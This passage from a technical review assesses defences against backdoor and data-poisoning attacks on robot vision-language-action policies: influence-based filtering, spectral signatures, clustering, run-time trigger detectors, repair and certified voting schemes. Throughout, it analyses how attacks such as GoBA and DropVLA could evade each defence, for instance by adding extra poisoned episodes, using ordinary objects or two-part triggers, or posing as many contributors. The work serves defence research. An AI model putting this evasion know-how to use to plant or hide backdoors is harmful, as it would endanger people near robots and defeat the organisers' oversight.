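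Much simpler measures can sometimes do almost as well. Given a random pair of one skilled and one less skilled demonstration from Robomimic, RoboDrop ranks them correctly 88% of the time. Ranking by length alone is correct 84% of the time, slightly more often than Quality over Quantity. Length works there partly because the less skilled operators were slow, and an attacker can easily avoid being slow.

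### Why ordinary rollouts miss a trigger

In CUPID's formula, every $s'$ comes from a rollout. If none of the rollouts contains the trigger, the score doesn't measure how a poisoned episode affects the robot when the trigger is present. The episode could still score badly by interfering with ordinary behaviour, but successful backdoors, such as the one Kalra and colleagues planted in a driving game, interfere very little.

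An episode that has almost no effect on ordinary rollouts gets a CUPID score near zero. That score places it between the helpful and harmful demonstrations, so a filter that removes only the worst fifth would probably keep it. A GoBA episode might get a positive score if its well-executed grasp helps the robot grasp other objects.

Demo-SCORE has the same problem, since it also learns from these rollouts. Its original classifier takes the robot's state as input rather than camera images, so it couldn't detect a suspicious object anyway. It might discard a poisoned episode whose arm positions resemble those in failed rollouts, but an attacker could avoid that by moving the arm normally.

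### A misleading background that the tests exposed

CUPID's Bookshelf experiment seems at first to contradict this argument. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf. If the book stood alone, it could pull horizontally, but if another book lay on top, it had to pull vertically so that the upper book didn't fall. The background was irrelevant, but it was unevenly distributed in the 120 demonstrations:

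| Scene | Background | Correct movement | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Another book on top | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Another book on top | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

Three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull. The policy learned this association and often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top. It succeeded in 44% of tests. CUPID identified horizontal pulls with a white background as the cause of the failures, and removing some of those demonstrations raised success to 84%. Each policy was tested in 25 rollouts, so the size of the 40-point gain is uncertain, but the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

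This resembles a backdoor, because an irrelevant image feature triggers the wrong behaviour. CUPID also found the responsible demonstrations without any prior information that the background mattered. Demo-SCORE apparently attributed the failures to the book on top, which appeared in the failed rollouts but did not cause the wrong behaviour.

However, every test rollout had a white background, which exposed the misleading feature. The original policy failed 14 of its 25 rollouts, so CUPID had many failures to trace. If every test had used a dark background, where all the demonstrations showed the vertical pull, the policy would probably have done well and CUPID would have had few failures to trace. An organiser looking for a planted trigger faces the same problem unless a test happens to include the trigger.

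The misleading association was also much more common than a typical planted one. It came from half the dataset, while Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes made up less than 1% of theirs. The experiment is good evidence that influence functions can find the source of a failure organisers have already seen, but it provides little evidence about whether they can find a backdoor that has never been active in a test.

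### How many poisoned episodes survive a 20% cut

Suppose a score carries no information about poisoning, so a poisoned episode is as likely as any other to be in the lowest 20%. If a dataset contains $m$ poisoned episodes and the organiser removes a share $r$, then

$$P(\text{all removed})\approx r^m,\qquad P(\text{none removed})\approx(1-r)^m$$

For three poisoned episodes and a 20% cut, the chance of removing all of them is 0.8%, and the chance of removing none is 51%. An attacker who wants at least three to survive can improve the odds by contributing one or two more:

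| Poisoned episodes contributed | All removed | None removed | At least three survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 51% | 51% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 41% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 33% | 94% |

On average, such a cut doesn't change the poisoning rate, because it removes clean and poisoned episodes in equal proportion. A score that rewards skill could raise the rate. Bühler and Schutera's dataset had three poisoned episodes out of 323. If all three survived a 20% cut, their share would rise from 0.93% to 1.16%.

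Discarding more data at random only slowly raises the chance of removing every poisoned episode. An organiser who kept a random third of the dataset would remove all three poisoned episodes 30% of the time. To have a 95% chance of removing all three, the organiser would have to discard about 98% of the dataset.

A score that helped identify poisoned episodes would do much better, but it would have to be very reliable. In the four real tasks, RoboDrop's 20% cut caught 86% of the non-expert episodes. If it caught poisoned episodes at the same rate and independently of one another, it would remove all three 64% of the time. However, nobody has measured the rate for poisoned episodes.

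### Could a reference set reveal the planted actions?

Methods that use verified episodes have a better chance of catching poisoned ones than methods based on rollouts, because they don't need the robot to fail first. Suppose someone has altered an episode so that the gripper opens while carrying a cup past a sticker. RoboDrop would look for verified steps in similar scenes, where the gripper stays closed. Training on the planted action would push the policy toward opening the gripper, so its gradient should conflict with those of the verified steps. Huang and colleagues found such conflicts in most of their comparisons, although they weren't testing a filter.

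The closest evidence from RoboDrop comes from a test on four sets of simulated tasks, in which the team shifted the actions in a tenth of the episodes by two seconds relative to the images. Removing the 10% of episodes that RoboDrop scored lowest raised average success from 84.0% to 91.6%, while removing a random 10% left it at 83.4%. On the longest tasks, RoboDrop ranked a shifted episode below a clean one 96% of the time, compared with 62% for Quality over Quantity. RoboDrop can therefore detect actions that don't match the images, even when the movement itself is normal.

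In that test, however, the fault affected the whole episode. DropVLA's attack can change just a few gripper commands, and averaging over the episode would hide much of the difference. If normal steps score 0.3 and planted steps score −0.3, planting 10 steps in a 250-step episode lowers its average only from 0.300 to 0.276. An organiser could look for the worst short stretch in each episode instead, but ordinary fumbles would then cause more false alarms.

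Quality over Quantity could be easier to fool because a planted step has to resemble only one verified step. Opening the gripper is normal at the end of most pick-and-place tasks, so a planted early opening might match one of those steps. Clean-label poisoning should get past both methods because the recorded actions are correct.

A reference set also has to cover the scenes in the pool. Ten verified episodes were enough for each of RoboDrop's real tasks, where all the demonstrations came from a similar setup. Ten for each of MolmoAct2's 1,222 community datasets would require more than 12,000 verified episodes. If a kitchen appears in no verified episode, the nearest matches could be too different for a conflict to be informative. The reference episodes must be free of poison, or they could raise the scores of the attacker's other episodes.

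RoboDrop's automatic version may have particular difficulty detecting rare poisoned episodes. It checks whether one bell curve or two fit the scores better and, if two do, removes the episodes that probably belong to the lower one. The tests used datasets with 10 to 40% non-expert episodes. Three poisoned episodes among hundreds might be too few to form a second group, and RoboDrop would then keep every episode.

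### Tracing a known failure to its source

If a robot does something strange and dangerous, the organiser could use influence functions to estimate which demonstrations encouraged those actions. This avoids the main weakness of ordinary rollouts, because the trigger was presumably present when the robot misbehaved. The organiser would not need to know what the trigger was.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar use in *IF-CPS*. They trained small controllers for six simulated systems, including a pendulum, a drone and a building's heating. For each system, they made 5 to 20% of the demonstrations faulty, then tried to identify the faulty ones by their influence. They call this poisoning, although the faulty demonstrations had no trigger.

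The results varied a lot. With 5% of demonstrations faulty, the team's method separated good and bad ones perfectly on the pendulum task, while standard influence functions ranked a random good demonstration above a random faulty one 72% of the time. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, with the same share faulty, standard influence functions did so only 7% of the time, which means they usually ranked the faulty demonstration higher. The team's method scored 45% on that task, no better than guessing. It beat standard influence functions in 18 of 24 comparisons, but each comparison used only three training runs.

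Poisoned episodes may be harder to trace because they reinforce one another. If three episodes teach the same trigger, removing one may change little because the other two still teach it. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that CUPID ranks demonstrations individually and does not account for these interactions. Harmless-looking scores therefore don't show that a suspect contributor's other episodes are safe.

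Tests on language models do include backdoors, and their results depend heavily on which behaviour the investigator traces. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) used gradient similarity to look for the training examples behind a conditional backdoor. Tracing the loss on the model's whole response ranked a poisoned example above a clean one only 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This rose to 73% when the researchers instead traced how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others. Even then, only about a third of the top-ranked 5% of examples were poisoned, compared with about a tenth for a random ranking. For a robot that drops a cup, tracing the moment when the gripper opened might likewise work better than tracing the whole rollout.

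## Detecting triggers in the data and in the trained policy

Influence functions are most useful after a robot has misbehaved, but an organiser would rather find a backdoor earlier. A trigger often leaves traces in the trained network, and security researchers have developed methods that look for them without knowing what the trigger is. Some of these methods use the traces to pick out poisoned training examples. They did very well on image classifiers, but they depend on class labels, which robot demonstrations don't have, and there appears to be no published test of them on a pooled robot dataset. Other methods monitor the policy while the robot works. Researchers have tested several on robots, and the best one catches most triggered rollouts, although it does less well on unfamiliar tasks.

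### Spectral signatures

An attacker can backdoor an image classifier by adding a small mark to pictures of planes in the training data and labelling them as birds. The "bird" class then contains two groups, real birds and marked planes. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) showed that the trained network tends to separate these groups internally. The mark predicts the label so reliably that the network learns to respond to it strongly.

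Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For every image with a given label, record the list of numbers $R(x_i)$ that a late layer of the network produces, and calculate the average list $\bar R$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these lists vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

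5. Remove the images with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network on the rest.

The organiser has to guess the largest plausible number of poisoned images, and the method removes one and a half times that many.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 marked images to one class, and in most runs the method removed nearly all of them. In one of the worst runs, 57 of 250 survived, but the retrained network followed the trigger only 2% of the time. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time. Scoring the raw pixels instead of the network's internal numbers did not work.

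The team also proved when the method is sure to succeed. If poisoned images make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class, and neither group has a standard deviation above $\sigma$ in any direction, it is enough that

$$\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average of one group. The rarer the poison, the further it has to stand out:

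| Poisoned share | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 11σ |
| 3 episodes in 323 (Bühler and Schutera's dataset) | 25σ |
| 3 episodes in 22,900 (SmolVLA's community data) | 214σ |

The method can work at shorter distances than these, and the team calls the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary. But the table shows why a result at 5 or 10% is weak evidence about a handful of episodes in a large pool.

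### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) sorts the images of each class into two groups instead of scoring them. It records the activity of the network's last hidden layer, compresses it to ten numbers per image, and runs k-means, a standard algorithm for dividing points into a chosen number of clusters.

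When set to find two clusters, k-means splits even a clean class in two, so the organiser has to work out whether one of the clusters is poisoned. The most reliable test is to train a new network without one cluster and see how it labels the images in that cluster. If it classifies most of the supposed speed-limit signs as stop signs, the cluster is probably poisoned. Comparing the clusters' sizes needs less computation. In clean classes, the larger cluster held at most about 70% of the images, while in poisoned classes the smaller cluster usually contained little besides the poison.

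With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews with 10 to 33% of the target class poisoned. These poisoning rates are high. On the traffic signs, the team could not plant a working backdoor at 10% or below, but robot researchers have planted one by poisoning less than 1% of episodes.

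Less obvious poison is harder to find. Poisoned and clean images separate poorly when the trigger is as subtle as one changed pixel, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), although Tran and colleagues did remove some single-pixel triggers. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The class contained 100 poisoned images among 800, and the test assumed that the organiser already knew which class to search. For most pairs of classes, the method found none of the poisoned images. Clean-label poisoning of robot data might be equally hard to find with spectral signatures.

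### Why pooled robot data strains these methods

Both methods compare examples with the same label. The network produces the same output for all of them, so an example stands out if different input features led to that output. Robot data is hard to group this way because actions are continuous, so few steps share exactly the same action, and whole episodes have no class labels. Instructions are a poor substitute for classes because community contributors word them inconsistently.

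An organiser whose data has no class labels would have to analyse the whole pool at once, and poisoned examples make up a smaller share of the pool than of a single class. Tran and colleagues' 250 marked images were 5% of their class but only 0.5% of the dataset. The direction of greatest variation in a pool may also reflect differences between laboratories rather than between poisoned and clean demonstrations.

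A simplified case shows how large this effect could be. If the average poisoned episode lies a distance $\Delta$ from the average clean one, the poison adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance. Two laboratories that each supply half the data, with averages a distance $L$ apart, add $L^2/4$. The poison therefore contributes more than the difference between laboratories only if

$$\Delta>\frac{L}{2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

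If 1% of the episodes were poisoned, they would have to be five times as far from the clean ones as the laboratories are from each other. If only three episodes in 22,900 were poisoned, they would have to be 44 times as far from the clean ones as the laboratories are from each other.

Filtering with spectral signatures could even make the dataset worse, because the organiser could discard honest data from an unusual laboratory and keep the poison. If a small laboratory supplies 5% of the data and a large one supplies the rest, the small laboratory's episodes lie 19 times as far from the overall average as the large one's, so their scores are 361 times as high.

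Two experiments with mixed classes seem to contradict this. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets", and their method still removed every marked car with that label. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 and still sorted about 99.9% of the images correctly, but they suggest this worked because the network never had to learn to tell a 7 from an 8. A robot policy has to learn the differences between laboratories, because the same action vector can produce different motions on different robots. Its activations therefore probably separate laboratories much more strongly than the classifier's activations separated 7s from 8s.

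The organiser could instead analyse each contributor's episodes separately. This would make poisoned episodes a larger share of the data analysed; three in a community dataset of 31, for example, are almost 10%. However, Tran and colleagues had thousands of images in each class, and 31 episodes may be too few to find a reliable direction. Each episode has hundreds of steps, but neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so they add little independent data. An attacker could also upload only poisoned episodes from one account, which would leave no clean ones for comparison.

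Some robot actions come close to being classes. A gripper command usually means either open or close, so an organiser could collect every step at which the gripper opens and look for a small group where it opens for an unusual reason. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it might work against DropVLA, which plants exactly that action. At DropVLA's lowest poisoning rate, though, the planted openings would probably make up less than 1% of the collected steps, far below the poisoned shares in the clustering experiments.

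### Searching data without classes

A method that doesn't need classes may be a better starting point. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) studies models trained on captioned pictures from the web. It compares each example with its nearest neighbours instead of looking for one direction across the whole dataset. Most poisoned examples stood out from the clean ones. Removing the most unusual 10% of a poisoned dataset and training a new model on the rest had little effect on ordinary performance. The method also found many examples that were noisy but not poisoned, so it might be worth running even where nobody suspects an attack.

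In a robot pool, an episode's nearest neighbours would mostly come from the same laboratory, so differences between laboratories should matter less. But an honest recording from a kitchen that appears nowhere else in the pool has no close neighbours either, so cutting 10% of the episodes could remove many recordings like it.

The closest test on recorded movement comes from simulated driving. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a pattern of movement by other vehicles. Smoothing the recorded trajectories before training helped somewhat, particularly when the planted action was sudden braking. Smoothing might similarly weaken a short burst of altered gripper commands, but it would leave GoBA's natural movements almost unchanged. It can also damage unpoisoned data, and some of the AXIS team's episodes no longer succeeded after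 smoothing.

Bühler and Schutera leave dataset auditing for robot arms to future work. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned text for language models that survived 11 data-level defences, including spectral signatures and activation clustering. This result gives some reason for caution, although the study did not test robot episodes from contributors.

### Watching the policy while it runs

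An organiser who can't find the poisoned episodes can still look for signs that a trigger has activated a backdoor in the policy. A run-time detector checks for these signs each time the policy chooses its next actions, and can stop the robot if it finds any.

STRIP, a 2019 method for image classifiers, alters the input in several ways and measures how much the predicted labels vary. A backdoored classifier tends to keep predicting the attacker's label while the trigger is visible, so unusually consistent predictions are suspicious. This is harder to apply to a robot policy, because the planted behaviour is not a single repeated output but a series of movements that depend on where the arm and the objects are.

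Newer detectors analyze the policy's internal computations. A VLA cuts its input into small pieces, such as patches of the image and parts of words, and represents each piece as a list of numbers called a *token*. A series of layers then transforms the tokens, and the policy uses the result to choose an action.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, measure how uncertain the model is about each token at each layer:

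$$u=\frac{V}{E+2V}$$

Here $V$ is the number of words and symbols the model can output, and $E$ is its total evidence for them, so uncertainty falls as $E$ grows. Normally, uncertainty varies widely across the image. The team found that a trigger made it almost uniform in the later layers and unusually varied at the start. TrustVLA combines these and related signs into one score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit based on clean rollouts.

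TrustVLA's detector caught 99.5% of 2,000 simulated rollouts with BadVLA's trigger and raised no false alarms on 2,000 clean ones. However, both attacks in the main tests require control of the model itself. BadVLA deliberately creates the kind of internal difference that TrustVLA measures, and a backdoor planted through episodes alone may produce a smaller difference.

### How TMT works

*TMT*, published in October 2026, describes a two-part detector. Its tests included GoBA and DropVLA, attacks that require only poisoned data. Both parts learn what is normal from trusted, trigger-free rollouts of the suspect policy. They don't need a clean copy of the policy or examples of the attack.

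**The token detector** checks whether the tokens entering the main network look normal. It uses flow matching, the technique with which SmolVLA learns actions. During fitting, a small network receives a blend of normal tokens $X$ and random noise $\epsilon$, along with the average token $c$ from the previous check, and learns to predict $\epsilon-X$. When the detector is in use, the input contains no noise. Since the noise averages zero, the best prediction is then $-X$, and the score measures how far the network $f$ is from it:

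$$s_{\text{token}}=\frac{\lVert X+f(X,0;c)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

Here 0 is the amount of noise, $N$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of each token. The score should be low for familiar tokens and higher for unfamiliar ones.

**The transition detector** checks how the tokens change between one layer and the next. If $H_\ell$ is the set of tokens at layer $\ell$, the change is

$$\Delta_\ell=\frac{H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

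where $\sigma_\ell$ is the usual size of changes at that layer. Another small network learns to predict $\Delta_\ell$ from $H_\ell$. The score is the average error for the $K$ tokens that it predicts worst, so a trigger that affects only a small part of the image can still raise it.

TMT sets a limit for each detector using further clean rollouts, and raises an alarm if either score exceeds its limit. These rollouts can include failures because TMT is designed to detect triggers, not the poor performance that ordinary bad data can cause.

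The transition detector monitors only one pair of layers. TMT selects the pair with the largest deviation once the token detector has flagged a rollout on a familiar task and the changes between layers also look abnormal. The results on unfamiliar tasks therefore come from a system that has already caught the attack once. If a trigger first appeared on an unfamiliar task, the organiser would probably have to rely on the token detector, which by itself caught only 0.6% of GoBA rollouts and 15.2% of DropVLA rollouts on such tasks.

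### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The TMT team tested backdoored versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA, on ten long simulated tasks. In the main test, they fitted the detectors on three tasks and evaluated them on the others. They then repeated the test with detectors fitted on all ten. They also adapted ten other methods, including LogpZO and FIPER, which other researchers designed to predict ordinary robot failures.

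In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of triggered rollouts that the detector caught, and the second is the percentage of clean rollouts with a false alarm.

| Detector | BadVLA, new tasks | GoBA, new tasks | GoBA, familiar tasks | DropVLA, new tasks | DropVLA, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100 / 0.6 | 83.4 / 8.6 | 95.4 / 0.6 | 73.6 / 0 | 100 / 1.3 |
| TrustVLA | 100 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 50.9 | 18.6 / 22.2 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 10.0 / 21.9 |
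| STRIP | 22.6 / 0 | 4.0 / 0 | 80.4 / 3.0 | 0.8 / 2.0 | 22.5 / 3.8 |
| LogpZO | 0 / 2.9 | 0.3 / 41.4 | 99.6 / 11.6 | 10.0 / 40.0 | 93.8 / 20.0 |
| FIPER | 0 / 1.7 | 5.1 / 1.1 | 69.6 / 3.8 | 26.0 / 0 | 100 / 6.9 |

STRIP and TrustVLA both do badly against GoBA on new tasks, but apparently for different reasons. STRIP gave a random triggered rollout a more suspicious score than a random clean one 94% of the time, so it was picking up a real signal. Its threshold, set on three other tasks, was wrong for the new ones. When all tasks were familiar, the ranking hardly changed, but the share of triggered rollouts it caught rose from 4% to 80%. TrustVLA ranked triggered rollouts as less suspicious than clean ones more often than not, even on familiar tasks, so a better threshold would not have helped.

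The comparison also included DUP-MS, which combines two kinds of statistics about the network's internal features and is the closest of the tested methods to spectral signatures. On new tasks it caught none of the BadVLA rollouts. Its scores separated them from clean rollouts almost perfectly, but the triggered rollouts had the *lower* scores. An organiser with no triggered examples could not know that low scores were suspicious.

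Under BadVLA, the robot moves away from the objects it should handle, which looks abnormal on any task. GoBA is harder to detect because the robot moves normally and only its choice of object is wrong. A new task also involves new objects and goals, so a detector trained on three tasks has little basis for distinguishing the user's new goal from the attacker's. LogpZO caught 99.6% of GoBA rollouts on familiar tasks but only 0.3% on new ones.

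TMT's transition detector performs much better, but its false alarms would be a problem in practice. Suppose a GoBA trigger appears in one of every 10,000 rollouts on new tasks. Over those 10,000 rollouts, TMT would raise about 857 false alarms and have about an 83% chance of detecting the trigger, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine. If all the tasks were familiar, about one in 60 would be. An organiser therefore gains a lot by fitting the detector on the tasks the robot will perform.

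An alarm also has to sound before the attack succeeds. TMT detected GoBA almost as soon as the trigger appeared, but on new tasks it took an average of 5.7 checks to detect DropVLA. In the original DropVLA experiments, the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds, so the robot might drop the first object before the alarm sounded.

On a real arm, the team fitted TMT on two tasks and tested it on two others. Both TMT and RND, a simple anomaly detector that used only the robot's state, caught every GoBA rollout and raised no false alarms. In simulation, RND had caught only 0.6% of GoBA rollouts on new tasks, with a false alarm rate of 37%. The real tasks were evidently easier, so they provide little evidence for TMT's more elaborate approach.

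All of these results also depend on the trusted rollouts being free of the trigger. Researchers can easily ensure this when they chose the trigger, but an organiser may not know what it is. If the trigger is an eggplant and the organiser's test kitchen contains one, the detector could learn that the triggered behaviour is normal.

### Removing the trigger from the image

A detector that finds the suspicious part of the image can remove it and let the robot carry on. After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for a small region that receives unusually high attention in the later layers, which means the model relies on it more when choosing an action. It covers the region and recalculates the score. If the score returns to normal, it paints over the region to match its surroundings. If no small region has this effect, TrustVLA switches to a safe mode.

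On a real arm with a BadVLA backdoor, the trigger reduced success to 1 out of 30 on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised success to 15 and 24 out of 30, close to the same policy's 17 and 28 without the trigger. Fu and colleagues do not claim that TrustVLA works on triggers outside the image or against backdoors designed to evade it.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, published a related method called Bera in February. It first calculates the average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the image tokens from clean, successful episodes. It then measures how unusual each new token $b_j$ is:

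$$s_j=(b_j-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(b_j-\mu)$$

Bera also divides the tokens into six groups by how much attention they receive in the later layers, and selects the group that receives the most. The robot arm has six joints, but there is no obvious reason why attention should divide the same way. Bera masks only the unusual tokens in that group, then rebuilds those parts of the image with a separate network.

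In tests on four real tasks with the grasping model DexGraspVLA, Bera cut the attack's average success rate from 93% to 8%. The robot completed its original task in 74% of triggered trials, compared with about 86% of trials without a trigger, so blocking the attack did not always restore normal behaviour. The test was fairly easy because the trigger was a checkerboard that covered a tenth of the view and 30% of the training data was poisoned. A red bottle cap that suited the scene was harder to remove, which is a concern because a malicious contributor would have good reason to choose an ordinary object.

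*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* describes a filter that learns from clean demonstrations which objects matter for the task, then cleans up the rest of the image before it reaches the policy. In principle, this could remove even an ordinary-looking object such as GoBA's box, because the task doesn't require it. But the organiser would need clean demonstrations of every task, and the filter could also hide an obstacle that the robot has to avoid.

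### Repairing the policy

Filtering the image leaves the backdoor in place, and continuing to train on clean demonstrations may not remove it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors that usually survived this training because they were hidden in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. However, the attacker in that paper controlled the base model and did not contribute episodes to a pool.

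A more direct approach is to train the model to give the right answer when the trigger is present. Chen and colleagues did this for handwritten digits by correcting the labels of the poisoned images and continuing to train. The repair took 14 passes through the corrected images, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to retrain from scratch.

The TMT team developed a robot version, called self-distillation, in which the backdoored policy supplies the right answers itself. It still behaves properly when the trigger is absent, so the team keeps a frozen copy of it as a teacher, $\pi$, and trains a second copy as a student, $\pi_\psi$. They set up the same scene with and without the trigger, and carry out the teacher's trigger-free actions in both. This produces pairs of matching observations, $o$ without the trigger and $\tilde o$ with it. For each instruction $u$, the student learns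 to give the teacher's trigger-free action in both cases:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2+\lVert\pi_\psi(\tilde o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2\right]$$

| Backdoor | Success with trigger, before repair | Success with trigger, after repair | Change in success without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 0% | 92.2% | −2.2 points |
| GoBA | 0.4% | 94.8% | −0.4 points |
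| DropVLA | 0% | 95.5% | +0.4 points |

The repair works very well in simulation, but someone must know the trigger and reproduce it, so it helps only after an alarm or an accident has exposed the backdoor. An organiser with a flagged rollout could recreate the scene and remove objects until the robot behaved properly. If one of 16 objects were the trigger, removing half of the remaining candidates at a time would identify it in four tests. This search would fail for a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as the version of DropVLA in the TMT tests, which required both a red dot in the image and the word "carefully" in the instruction. Removing either one would stop the behaviour, so an organiser who found the dot might never suspect the word.

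The student also starts as an exact copy of the backdoored policy, so if the attacker planted a second trigger that does not appear in the paired observations, training does not directly remove it.

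## Limiting how much any one contributor can change

An organiser can limit the damage a poisoned episode does without recognising it as poisoned. Several methods restrict how far one contributor's data can change the robot's behaviour, whatever the data contains, and some of them provide a mathematical guarantee. The drawback is usually that each model trains on less data, and the guarantee fails if one party can pose as many contributors. There appears to be no published test of such a guarantee on a VLA trained on pooled demonstrations.

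### A vote between separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes dividing the training data into non-overlapping parts, training a separate model on each, and having the models vote on every decision. A poisoned example can influence only the model trained on its part, so poison in $r$ parts can change at most $r$ votes.

Suppose 20 institutions each supply one part of a pooled robot dataset, one model is trained on each part, and the 20 models vote on whether the gripper should stay closed. Without corruption, 14 vote "closed" and six vote "open". In the worst case, every corrupted model would otherwise have voted "closed", so each one moves a vote from "closed" to "open". With three corrupted institutions, "closed" still wins 11 to 9. With four, the vote is tied, and with five, "open" wins 11 to 9.

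Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the option with the lower number. If "closed" is option 0 and "open" is option 1, the 14-to-6 vote tolerates four corrupted institutions. With the numbering reversed, it tolerates three. For $n_1$ votes against $n_2$, the general rule is

$$r_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 0 if a tie goes to the winner and 1 if it goes to the runner-up. An organiser could therefore number the options so that ties go to the safer action.

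The rule also covers backdoors, because it applies to any input the models receive, including one with a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that this works only if the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. That may not always be true for robots, since an invented word lowered the success rate even of Bühler and Schutera's unpoisoned policy. But the robot can count the votes at every step, so it could stop whenever the margin is too small for the number of corrupted institutions the organiser wants to tolerate.

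All of a contributor's data has to stay in one part. Levine and Feizi assign each image separately, using a fixed rule called a hash function, which works against an attacker who can add only a few images. If an organiser split 6,400 robot episodes into 20 parts this way, an institution that supplied 320 episodes would have about 16 in every part, and three were enough to plant a backdoor in a dataset the size of one part. The assignment must also depend only on the contributor. If the organiser assigned contributors to parts in alphabetical order, one new account could move many of the others to different parts.

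In tests on image classifiers, the guarantee was weaker for harder tasks. For at least half of the test images, the vote provably withstood adding or removing more than 500 training images on handwritten digits, 20 on traffic signs, and nine on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Hard tasks need more training data per model, which leaves fewer models to vote. A better voting scheme may not help much, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this one is already within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that the models need as little training data as possible.

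### Voting on a sequence of actions

A robot makes hundreds of decisions in an episode, and an attacker may need to change only one of them. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) extended the vote to policies trained by offline reinforcement learning, which learn from recorded actions and rewards. They divided the dataset into 50 parts without splitting any recording, and tested the method on two video games and simulated highway driving.

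COPA can take a separate vote at each step or add up the votes from several recent steps. Suppose 20 models vote 12 to 8 to keep the gripper closed at the current step, and voted 16 to 4 for the same action at each of the previous three. If ties go to "closed", the current vote alone tolerates two corrupted models. Over all four steps the total is 60 to 20, and each corrupted model can reduce that margin of 40 by at most eight, so the combined vote tolerates at least five.

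Adding up votes helps only when the right action stays the same from one step to the next. It made the guarantee stronger in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, but often weaker in the other two environments. On a robot arm, it would probably protect the long stretch when the gripper is carrying a cup but delay the cup's release.

COPA can also calculate the lowest total reward that a given amount of poisoning could cause. It finds every action the attacker could cause at each step and follows all the resulting sequences. This requires a simulator that always responds to an action in the same way, and the number of sequences grows quickly. If 30 steps in an episode each had two possible actions, COPA would have to follow about a billion sequences.

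### Replacing the vote for continuous actions

COPA works only where the policy chooses from a list of actions, but most of a robot arm's actions are continuous. The models that O'Neill and colleagues trained do choose from a list, because they divide each dimension of an action into 256 bins, and an organiser could let separate models vote on the bin. However, models that agree to within a few millimetres could still split their votes between neighbouring bins. If the leading bin won by five votes to four, a single corrupted model could change the result.

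Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, take the median of the models' predictions instead. With an odd number of models $T$, of which $n$ predict a value below some limit, the median stays below the limit as long as the number of corrupted models is no more than

$$R=n-\left\lceil\frac{T}{2}\right\rceil$$

If 17 of 21 models output a speed below 10 centimetres a second, for example, the median stays below that speed even if up to six models are corrupted. On ordinary prediction tasks, the method could guarantee the accuracy of up to half of the test predictions when 1% of the training data was corrupted, and up to 30% when 4% was corrupted.

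The median works well for a speed limit or a gripper width. It works less well for a whole movement, because the robot could take its sideways motion from a model that goes left around a bottle and its forward motion from one that goes right. It can still work well on a real control problem. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) takes the median of a policy's overlapping predictions for the same moment, some of which an attacker has corrupted while the robot is running. In the test with the most data, the robot succeeded in 135 of 200 episodes with the median and 67 with the ordinary average. But those predictions all came from one policy, so if it had a backdoor, they would probably all give the same wrong action.

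Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid voting on actions altogether. They use differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, which adds enough random noise during training that no single recording can change the result much. If $J$ is the average reward of a policy trained on clean data and $b$ is the largest possible reward, a policy trained on poisoned data earns at least

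$$e^{-\varepsilon}(J-b\delta)$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ measure how much the poisoned recordings can alter the outcome. The method covers continuous actions and unpredictable environments. It guaranteed that performance would fall by no more than half with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA.

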